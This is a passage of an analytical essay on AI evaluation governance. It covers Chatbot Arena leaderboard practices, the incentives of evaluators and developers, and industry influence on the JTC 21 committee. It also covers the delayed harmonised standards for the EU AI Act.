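Chatbot Arena is a popular website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model versions there in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The site let a few developers do this without publishing all the scores. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflated those developers' ratings.

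Other practices also favoured large closed developers. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. In an experiment, training a model on a large share of Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site had also quietly retired 205 of its 243 public models, and 64% of the retired models were open-weight or fully open.

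Several researchers on the study worked for Cohere, a developer whose models competed on the site, and they disclosed this. Cohere stood to gain from the reforms they proposed, such as a ban on withdrawing scores. This conflict of interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and an outsider without models on the site might never have noticed the problem.

### Who else has a stake, and why rivals' costs matter

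Organisations that sell tests benefit from standards that require outside testing, especially the kind they sell. They also have a reason not to upset their customers. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they take money from the developers they assess. The proposals of Brundage and colleagues would bring more work to some of their own employers, including Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models, and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. But their report calls for safeguards against this kind of conflict, such as disclosure of financial ties and new ways of paying auditors.

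An insurer should want a test that predicts claims, whoever looks bad as a result. But it can also protect itself by refusing to cover AI, and Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have already asked governments to let them exclude AI risks. A deployer, such as a hospital that uses an AI system on patients, has reason to want a realistic test because it suffers when the system fails. But if a certificate would protect it from lawsuits, it may be happy with an easy test. These are guesses based on incentives, and real insurers and hospitals may want something else.

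Large developers can gain from a strict standard that costs them money if it costs small rivals a larger share of their revenue. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose a standard requires tests that cost 5 million euros per model. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company with 10 billion euros in sales, but 25% for one with 20 million, which may well force the smaller company out of the market. If the large company then picks up half of its rival's customers and earns a 60% margin on them, it makes an extra 6 million euros a year, more than the 5 million it paid for the tests, even if the tests did nothing for safety.

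A large developer may therefore support a strict standard because it sincerely worries about dangerous models or because it wants fewer competitors. Its position on the details can help distinguish these motives. A company that mainly wants fewer competitors would oppose public funding for small developers' tests and exemptions for models too weak to be dangerous, while one concerned about safety should have little objection to either.

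Chatbot Arena shows that a test's rules can favour large closed developers, but it doesn't show that those developers designed the rules to do so. Singh and colleagues think some of the problems built up as the organisers made one concession after another to large companies.

### Developers also need tests that people believe

Developers of reliable AI systems have an incentive to lobby for strict tests, even if other developers prefer weak ones. Suppose half of the AI systems on offer to hospitals are reliable and worth 100,000 euros a year each, while the other half are unreliable and worth 20,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 60,000. A credible test would let the maker of a reliable system charge up to 100,000, so the test is worth up to 40,000 euros a year per customer to that maker. A test that every system passes would be worth nothing to the same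 maker, because hospitals still couldn't tell which systems are reliable.

This argument works best when the customer suffers from a bad product. A hospital will pay more for a system that makes fewer mistakes with its patients. But if a model helps strangers break into other people's networks, most of the victims never bought it, and the buyers may pay nothing extra for a safer model. Market pressure should therefore support strict tests of reliability more than strict tests of dangerous abilities, which regulators worry about most.

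Developers might still want credible tests of dangerous abilities for other reasons, such as avoiding a scandal that brings harsher laws for the whole industry. But each would benefit from the industry's good reputation even if only its rivals paid for thorough testing.

### Where the comparison with stock options fails

The FASB had a great advantage over a committee on AI evaluation because it could reject zero as the cost of options without settling exactly how to value them. Reasonable AI evaluation methods can rank two models differently, as with the banking tasks, or give different results on whether a model is dangerous at all.

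Option pricing also had a well-understood formula and a market in similar options for comparison. There is no market price for how dangerous a model is. Gringras estimated how well a combined safety score from four benchmarks would generalise, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfectly reliable), and got 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The interval was bound to be wide with only six models and four benchmarks, so the combined score may be anywhere from useless to quite good.

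AI developers' objections therefore deserve more patient consideration than those of the technology companies in 1993, many of which were defending a figure that was plainly wrong. Unfortunately, this also makes it easier for a developer with bad motives to find a respectable argument.

The unsettled science is a much weaker excuse for hiding how a test was done. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that even a score free of leaks can be impossible to interpret if nobody reports the software and effort used to produce it. A developer can state in one sentence that a model had one attempt, a million tokens and its safeguards on, without anyone first agreeing on the right number of attempts. Even the opponents of the stock option rule were willing to disclose their figures in a footnote.

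## Who sits on the committees that write AI standards

Whether a standard allows a model one attempt or fifty depends partly on who drafts it. JTC 21, the committee writing the European standards for the AI Act, has more than 200 experts and publishes no list of them, whereas the FASB publicly names its seven members. Outsiders know about JTC 21's make-up mostly from a campaign group's LinkedIn searches and a questionnaire the committee gave its own members.

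### How people get a seat

Companies can't join JTC 21 directly. A company joins a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, pays a membership fee and asks for a place on that body's AI committee. This is called a mirror committee because it follows the work of the European one. The national body appoints experts to the European working groups, which draft the standards. The experts or their employers usually pay for travel and hotels.

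Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, an investigation from January 2025, draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. One of them, Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, explained that a company can join the national body of every EU country where it has a branch, so Google can join many while a small German manufacturer can join only one. Other interviewees said that large companies pay consultants to take part in countries where they have no office. Consultants don't have to name their clients publicly.

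### Seats, votes and influence over the draft

An expert in a working group can propose text and object to other people's, but only the national bodies vote on the finished draft. Each national body decides how to vote in its mirror committee, so a company that wants votes has to persuade the mirror committees of several countries.

By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry has more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch mirror committees. Civil society has 4% of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones. The 52-member Dutch committee includes more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

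Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. The rules require them to present the position their national body has agreed, but they still have some discretion. One expert said that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object.

Many committee members do very little. An officer on one national committee estimated that twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part for years, committees often start with no draft and ask for contributions. A company can submit a written policy it already uses internally. If the committee builds on that text, the company complies from the start, while its rivals have to change their practices.

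A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI work, and was also JTC 21's editor for the matching European standard on quality management. An expert active in both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed hard to use the international text for the AI Act. Others objected that it defined risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a firm could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own opportunities for profit.

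JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only what fitted the Act. The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. Although the companies had the editor and the starting text, they didn't get the standard they wanted. But the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that the companies didn't mind the delay.

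### The count of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who, by their own account or someone else's, were involved in JTC 21.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55% of the JTC21 members the group identified. The group searched LinkedIn for variations on "JTC21", added people whom others had described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles. It couldn't confirm every name, and it acknowledges the list is incomplete.

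Industry's majority is small enough that the experts missing from the count could reverse it. If the committee had exactly 200 experts, the search missed 57 of them. Industry's true share would be 39% if none of the 57 worked for corporations or consultancies, and 68% if all of them did. The search may well have overstated industry's share, because consultants find clients through LinkedIn, while civil servants have much less reason to advertise a committee seat there. Corporate Europe Observatory seems too confident when it says it sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online.

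By contrast, the European Commission says a March 2025 questionnaire showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" supply more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission gives no response rate, and two months earlier it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

The two results may differ only in how they classify consultants. Suppose everyone in the last row of the table works for a public authority or some other body outside industry. The non-industry groups then have 65 of the 143 people and need 72 for a majority. They would reach it if seven of the 24 consultants ticked "independent" on the questionnaire. Some consultants are independent, and others work for Microsoft under another name. Outsiders cannot tell which are which without a list of their clients.

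Neither figure provides much information about the largest technology companies. More than half of the corporate experts work for European firms, in fields as different as telecoms and medical devices, and most of those firms have a single representative. American corporations employ nearly a quarter of the 54, or about 13 people. That is 9% of everyone on the list, the same share as civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that a few giants dominate the committee therefore depends much more on its interviews than on its count.

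### Colleagues who speak for different countries

In JTC 21's meetings, people hear only a speaker's name and country. One experienced expert, who spoke anonymously, described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions. It looked like consensus until one realised that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier had also seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who was representing another country.

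This could matter because consensus depends on which interests object, not on how many people do. In a working group of twenty, seven people might object to a rule requiring testers to give a model fifty attempts. If they come from seven countries and seven employers, the convenor, who chairs the group, has good reason to keep negotiating. If all seven work for one developer, they represent one interest out of fourteen, and the convenor could reasonably record the objection and move on.

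The interviewees were mostly critics of industry, and they named no company or meeting. Colleagues may also agree simply because they know the same facts. Still, Dornier spoke on the record, and the membership rules plainly allow what both of them described. Minutes that listed the speakers' employers would show how often this happens.

### What keeps other people out

EU law reserves a place in standardisation for four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. People in the field call them Annex III organisations, after the part of the regulation that sets out the criteria for them. They can send experts and comment on drafts, but they can't vote.

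The EU pays the four organisations about 4.2 million euros a year in total for their work on all standards, not only AI, according to European Commission figures. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives 366,000 euros of that. Farrell and Simcoe cite a cost of 50,000 dollars a year per standards body for larger companies. At that rate, a firm would spend 350,000 dollars a year to take part in seven countries. The estimate is old and rough, but it suggests that a single company can spend about as much on JTC 21 as ETUC gets from the EU for all its standards work.

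Access and experience are obstacles as well as money. Someone from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents, and that some of the other participants had worked on standards for twenty years. *Proposal of the Annex III*, a joint paper by the small-business organisation SBS and the other three Annex III organisations, says their members have no systematic way into the national bodies, which hold the votes and appoint the experts. The organisations also have no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC committees. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's work programme closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, so some of the debate had ended before these groups could take part.

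### How the Commission and the chair answer

The European Commission accepts that industry has a central role. It says that translating legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who build AI systems, and that private companies will be the main users of those specifications. It also told Corporate Europe Observatory that there are clearly more civil society experts in JTC 21 than in the committees for other safety laws.

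Some of them hold important positions. SBS, rather than a technology giant, convenes the working group writing the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This may be the most valuable position in the committee, because the convenor judges whether the group has reached consensus. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and consumer experts sit in every working group.

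Seven Commission officials are also registered as observers. They attend meetings and explain the law but don't draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope, structure and the level of detail in their technical requirements. The checklist they used is encouraging for anyone who wants real evaluation standards, because it calls for tests that other people can reproduce and for requirements on a product's properties rather than on the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

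Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise everything they can. He also said that many stakeholders prefer standards that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements.

The Commission's case has a gap because, by its own account, it holds no document showing whom JTC 21's experts work for. Its officials can open the committee's online folders, but the member list there shows only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission can review a draft for compliance with the law, but it has only the questionnaire for judging whether the people who wrote the draft were a balanced group.

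### What the courts require

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice make the secrecy harder to defend. James Elliott Construction (2016) began when a builder sued the supplier of crushed stone that had caused a building in Dublin to crack. The Irish courts asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a European standard for such stone. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it, even though a private body wrote it. The Court also said that the Commission must subject the work of the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring".

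In Public.Resource.Org (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, partly to protect the copyright of CEN, whose members sell the texts. The Court ruled for the groups, holding that people have an overriding interest in being able to read rules that are part of the law.

Both judgments concern finished standards, and the European Commission reads them narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect, so there can be no overriding public interest in seeing drafts, agendas or minutes. It also says that disclosing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so it must refuse. On this reading, people get a right to see a standard at about the time they can no longer change it. They can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the drafters have made most of the choices.

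The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the Court took no position on minutes or lists of participants. The commercial argument for withholding documents is more convincing for drafts than for lists of participants. CEN's members sell standards, and customers seem unlikely to stop buying them after learning which companies the authors work for.

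### The Ombudsman's decision

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to make the experts' affiliations public, have consultants disclose their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had earlier said it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, which she found hard to reconcile with the case law.

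In its January answers to the campaigners, the European Commission (2025) confirmed that the committee's experts can see the minutes and the list of participants but the public can't. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that supplies AI systems.

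That is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but not to hide them, since a company's engineer could disclose who employs them and still keep their seat.

The campaigners overstated their case in places too. They quoted the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The full rule applies when someone passes on information that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. But the non-profit expert they interviewed understood the rules as banning any discussion of who was on the committee.

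Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjected their standards to meaningful review, and was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so.

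The Ombudsman can't enforce these suggestions, so the Commission can ignore them. Her decision also doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit and she examined only whether the Commission had supervised them properly.

### A packed meeting in 1980

Companies have packed a standards vote before. The US Supreme Court described one such case in Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988). The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members were to vote on whether the code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electric wires inside a building, at a time when most conduit was steel.

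Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. The companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. Allied's recruits included its sales agents, staff from divisions that sold nothing electrical, and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits' votes, it would have passed by 390 to 164.

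The association's board let the result stand because the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, then sued under American competition law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages, which that law triples. The jury also found that Allied had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe.

Allied argued that it was immune because American law protects people who lobby the government together, and governments adopt the code. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Companies may lobby legislators and argue from accurate evidence inside a standards body. But if they fill a private body with voters who share their financial interest, they can be liable for the damage the resulting standard does in the market, apart from any government adoption.

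The judgment would be of limited use against a lenient AI test. Indian Head could sue because it had lost sales. Developers who pack a committee to keep out a strict test may harm patients, job applicants or the victims of a hacked network, but they don't necessarily shut out a competitor, and competition law was written to protect competitors and customers. To pack JTC 21, a company would also have to place people in one mirror committee after another over several years, and outsiders who can't see who employs the experts would have trouble noticing.

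### What membership figures can prove

In the steel case, the head count decided the outcome because each member present had one vote and the recruits all voted the same way. Industry's 55% share on JTC 21 doesn't amount to a majority for lenient standards, because the committee's experts don't vote in the ballots and the 54 from corporations have no single interest in how to test AI. A medical device maker that buys its models may want a much tougher test than the company that sells them.

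A low industry share of the seats wouldn't mean that a committee is free of industry influence either. A group with a tenth of the seats could still shape the text if only five people write it and two of them belong to that group. The FASB gave industry no seats, yet it still retreated on accounting for stock options.

Membership figures are better evidence of who is missing. With two members out of 89, civil society can't follow a dozen British drafts at once, however good its arguments are. This is especially worrying for the AI Act because, as Corporate Europe Observatory notes, citing the French researchers Gornet and Maxwell, the EU is using harmonised standards for the first time to certify respect for fundamental rights. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), Gornet and Maxwell still see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.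 But engineers have no special expertise in how much discrimination is acceptable, so the argument that industry knows best is weaker here than for the flammability of toys.

To find out whether companies have skewed a standard, someone would have to compare successive drafts and trace each change to the person who proposed it. The quality-management dispute is more informative than any count of committee members because people know who edited the original text, who objected and what happened to the text.

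The general character of the standards is harder to attribute to company influence. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, says JTC 21's standards focus on procedure and documentation, which is roughly what the companies are said to prefer. But Hallensleben says that standards bodies tend to focus on process anyway, and they were doing so long before Microsoft took part in meetings about AI.

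## The late standards for the EU AI Act

JTC 21's work for the AI Act is the best-documented test so far of whether a standards body can deliver AI standards on time. The European Commission set written deadlines, and the catalogues of standards sellers and national bodies record when many of the drafts reached each stage. By early December 2026, the committee had finished the standard for one of the ten areas the Commission had asked it to cover.

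### Five years to the first standard

CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission asked for standards before the legislature had finished the law. Its *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) says the work should prepare the technical ground for the future law. The Commission made the request official on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025.

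The EU published the final Act on 12 July 2024, when most of that period had passed. Two months later, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission drafted an amended request in January 2025 but did not adopt it until 23 June, after the first deadline.

*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025) set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. They had already told Euronews in April that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025). The decision also gave them two months to submit an updated work programme, which made it due only about a week before the standards.

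The second deadline was 31 August 2025, according to the Commission's decision, which is the legal text. The committee's secretariat told EU governments in September 2025 that it was August 2026, according to the slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The secretariat may have confused the deadline with the date when most of the rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply, which was August 2026.

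The first standard to come out was EN 18286, on quality management. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* by Adam Leon Smith, who tracks the committee's drafts on a public website. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory* (2026), and announced its publication on 30 July.

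According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal in October. The standard became applicable on 14 October. Providers, meaning the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name, are now presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires them to have a quality management system, if they follow the standard.

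### The other nine areas

The rest were still in development in October 2026. The table gives the latest recorded status of each. The dates for risk management, cybersecurity and logging come from three catalogue pages (*AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, where "prEN" marks a draft) on the site of the standards seller iTeh Standards. The dates for accuracy, robustness and transparency come from *AI trustworthiness framework* and related pages by DIN, the German national standards body. The others come from *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list published by the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité.

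| Area | Main document | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026, publication planned for March 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |
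| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project opened on 4 August 2026 |

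The drafts on risk management and logging were planned to go to enquiry in February 2025, so both were about 15 months late. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, before either standard is due to be published, so the Commission would presumably have to extend or replace it.

Accuracy and robustness, the two areas closest to AI evaluation, are the furthest behind. They used to share a single draft. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a Serbian catalogue page, lists that draft with a May 2026 stage code that normally means a text is ready for enquiry. By July the draft's number was being used for transparency, and in August accuracy and robustness became separate projects. The drafters can probably reuse much of the old text.

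The accuracy standard could still arrive before the rules it supports, which now apply from 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, an accuracy draft would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026. If the committee published the standard straight after the enquiry, without answering comments or holding a second vote, the enquiry could start as late as about May 2027. The committee has been allowed to do this since October 2025.

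### The emergency measures of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the two bodies' committees, met jointly on 14–16 October 2025 and adopted a package of measures they called exceptional. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the package's two main parts.

The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. According to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), the fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

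The boards also allowed a draft that passed its enquiry to be published without a formal vote. The committee would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

The ordinary rules of CEN and CENELEC already let a draft skip the formal vote if it needs no technical changes after the enquiry, and this becomes the normal route in 2027. Under the emergency rule, a draft skips the formal vote even if the comments show that it needs technical changes. A national body that likes a draft but finds a mistake in one of its tests can normally vote yes at the enquiry and expect the committee to correct the mistake. Under the emergency rule, it has to accept the mistake for now or vote against the whole draft.

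In *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported strong opposition within the committee. The leaders of several of the standards then wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the usual process (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). They argued that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation.

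CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. This answers part of the complaint, since a small group can't publish a standard that the national bodies reject. But the ISO and IEC definition of consensus also requires an attempt to reconcile conflicting arguments, and working groups have little opportunity for that when they receive a finished draft for final comments. A small group is also easier to influence, especially when outsiders don't know who employs its members. The project leaders had an interest of their own, because they stood to lose control of their texts, but they also knew best how far apart the two sides were.

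The measures didn't achieve their aim. The planned publication dates for the cybersecurity, risk management and logging standards all fall in 2027. The one standard that arrived in 2026 seems to have had a formal vote after all, because the catalogue page, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that one closed on 11 June. Without the measures, the other drafts might have been even later. The committee also adopted a milder remedy, which shortens arguments without excluding anyone from them. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar that sets strict time limits for resolving comments.

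### What the texts require by way of testing

EN 18286 is a process standard. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), requires the provider to write test plans and procedures that suit the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The plans and procedures must include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. They must also follow best practice and be reproducible, which means stating the test conditions.

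The provider chooses the methods and the limits. Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applications. One decides that its system passes if it wrongly rejects fewer than 2% of qualified applicants, and the other sets the limit at 10%. Both could satisfy the clause if they documented their tests properly. An authority could still object that 10% isn't an appropriate level of accuracy under the Act, but the standard contains no number to support the objection.

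The draft therefore leaves the provider at least five of the seven choices that an evaluation standard has to settle: the property, the tasks, the effort, the scoring and the pass level. It does more about reporting, requiring a provider to keep written evidence of its results and give authorities the documents they need to check compliance. This should make it harder to hide a weak test from regulators, but the public and rival companies can't see the records.

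CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its clause on testing, which covers test plans, trials in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting, takes up only about three of the draft's 71 pages. The draft does settle one old dispute in favour of the Act by covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and expressly excluding risks to the organisation itself.

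The Commission's request gives a good idea of what the accuracy standard will require. Providers would have to select and declare their own accuracy measures and levels, then measure and validate them reliably. The standard should supply measures for particular kinds of system only "where justified". For robustness, the request only requires the committee to cover everything in the relevant paragraph of the Act. The old joint draft was meant to provide "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning general rules for every sector, and a method for adapting them to particular uses.

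Bias isn't one of the ten areas, and the secretariat lists the bias standard among those that supplement the main standards. Its title includes "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias". The draft on computer vision, prEN 18281, may come closest to an evaluation standard, because it is the only major JTC 21 draft on the Luxembourg list with "evaluation methods" in its title. It was also still in development in July.

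The Commission asked for general standards, and no single accuracy figure makes sense for every high-risk system, so the missing pass levels do not prove corporate influence. A face-recognition system that is 99% accurate would misidentify 1,000 people a day at a border with 100,000 daily travellers, while the same accuracy might be excellent for a program that sorts job applications. Pass levels have to come from standards for particular uses, which the committee has barely started to write.

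### Was the committee unusually slow?

EN 18286 missed the Commission's first deadline by more than 14 months and its second by more than ten, but it was not slow for a European standard. CEN and CENELEC adopted it 3.1 years after the request of May 2023, which is the average drafting time for a harmonised standard written in Europe. The Commission then cited it within about three months, whereas submission and citation together usually take 1.2 years.

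The first deadline gave the committee less than two years for all ten areas, some of which had no earlier standards to build on, so it is not surprising that the committee missed it. If the planned dates hold, the cybersecurity, risk management and logging standards will have taken 3.6, 3.9 and 4.0 years, which is slow but not extraordinary. The accuracy and robustness standards had already taken more than three years when they became separate projects, and they have no public completion date.

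Meeting the new legal date also depends on the Commission continuing to work quickly. If it cites the risk management standard three months after publication, providers will have about five months to apply it before December 2027. At the average pace, the Commission would cite it in the middle of 2028.

Smith compares the AI standards with other late European standards:

- Cement: the revision of the main standard, EN 197-1, has dragged on for over a decade, and the industry has had to look for other ways to sell its products.
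- Radio equipment: the EU had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025. Nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an outside body to assess their products, when they could otherwise have done it themselves.
- Medical devices: harmonised standards for the new regulations were so late that companies had to rely on standards that merely represented the state of the art.

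AI developers had no part in delaying the cement and radio standards, so a European standard can be late without their lobbying. This doesn't rule out that they delayed the AI standards, since other companies may have lobbied over cement and radios. But the delays frustrated the cement industry and raised costs for radio manufacturers, so standards can evidently be very late even when most of the companies concerned want them.

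Smith picked his examples because they were late, so they can't show how common such delays are. The averages are better evidence for that.

### Why it took so long

The changing law probably delayed the committee somewhat, since the committee spent almost 14 months drafting for an Act that the legislature was still rewriting. But the law was probably not the main obstacle, because the risk management draft took another 22 months to reach its enquiry after the final text appeared. The Commission also wrote in its 2025 decision that the scope of the requested standards should stay the same, although it updated the detailed requirements.

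Unsettled science better explains the order in which the standards are arriving. Smith points out that the regulator asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Other industries have decades of practice in quality management, but nobody has comparable experience in measuring robustness across every kind of AI system, and the robustness standard is among the last to arrive. But corporate resistance would produce the same order, because a company that fears tests has much more reason to fight over accuracy than over paperwork.

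The committee was also short of suitable experts. The EU-funded project StandICT.eu issued a public call, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, for experts on those two subjects. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the project has paid more than 7 million euros to over 900 experts across information technology, an average of roughly 8,000 euros each. That might pay for a few weeks of a specialist's time, but not for years of drafting.

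In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. But more people didn't always help. The secretariat told EU governments that many of the new experts had never drafted a standard.

The emergency measures were a rough test of whether the size of the drafting group was the problem. The logging draft, which seems to have been among those fast-tracked, reached its enquiry seven months after the measures. The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity, which seem to have stayed with the ordinary working groups, reached theirs three weeks before logging did. Accuracy and robustness belonged to the same trustworthiness framework as logging, yet they fell further behind. A smaller group evidently wasn't enough to fix the delays, although the drafts it received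 were already the most delayed.

The best evidence of corporate resistance is the dispute over using ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, which critics say delayed the committee by more than a year. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that in September 2024 the committee also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, though these may be the ones already under dispute. Resistance may well have delayed the quality management standard, but it was still the first to be ready. The other nine areas were held up for longer, whatever the cause.

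Simcoe compared internet standards with documents that nobody has to follow, and a similar comparison can be made for JTC 21. It published technical reports on conformity assessment and data governance in 2024 and on environmental sustainability in 2025, well before any standard for the Act. We would expect this if conflict caused the delay. But the comparison is weaker here than it was for the internet, because a report that surveys a subject is also much easier to write than a standard that has to match a law clause by clause.

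The committee's own files could separate these causes much better. Someone with access could take the clauses on testing and check who objected to each proposed method, and for how long:

- If nobody proposed a method, or the academics disagreed among themselves, the science was probably the obstacle.
- If most independent experts agreed on a method and developers kept reopening the question, resistance is more likely.
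- If drafts sat untouched for months between meetings, the committee lacked labour.
- If drafts with paid editors moved faster than similar drafts without them, that would also point to labour. The Commission has given CEN and CENELEC several grants for the AI standards, so this comparison may be possible.

Public evidence suggests that the quality management standard is late mostly because the deadline was unrealistic and European standards normally take a long time to develop. For accuracy and robustness, the lack of settled methods probably matters more. Companies may have added months to either delay, but nobody outside the committee can say how many.

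### How lateness became a reason to postpone the law

In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson said the Commission might consider "alternative solutions" if the standards were late, Kroet reported. One option was for the Commission to write common specifications itself. The EU eventually changed the dates in the law. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Council and the Parliament adopted it in 2026.

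Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The official reasons for the postponement included the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The argument for postponing seemed reasonable. The Commission hadn't cited any standards for the Act by 2 August 2026, the original date, so providers would have had to prove compliance without them, which is hardest for small companies.

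Business groups pressed hard for the Omnibus. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites an analysis in which the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. At one consultation event, the organisers polled the audience on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". A Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner said another consultation had only 11 or 12 participants, all but one of them from industry.

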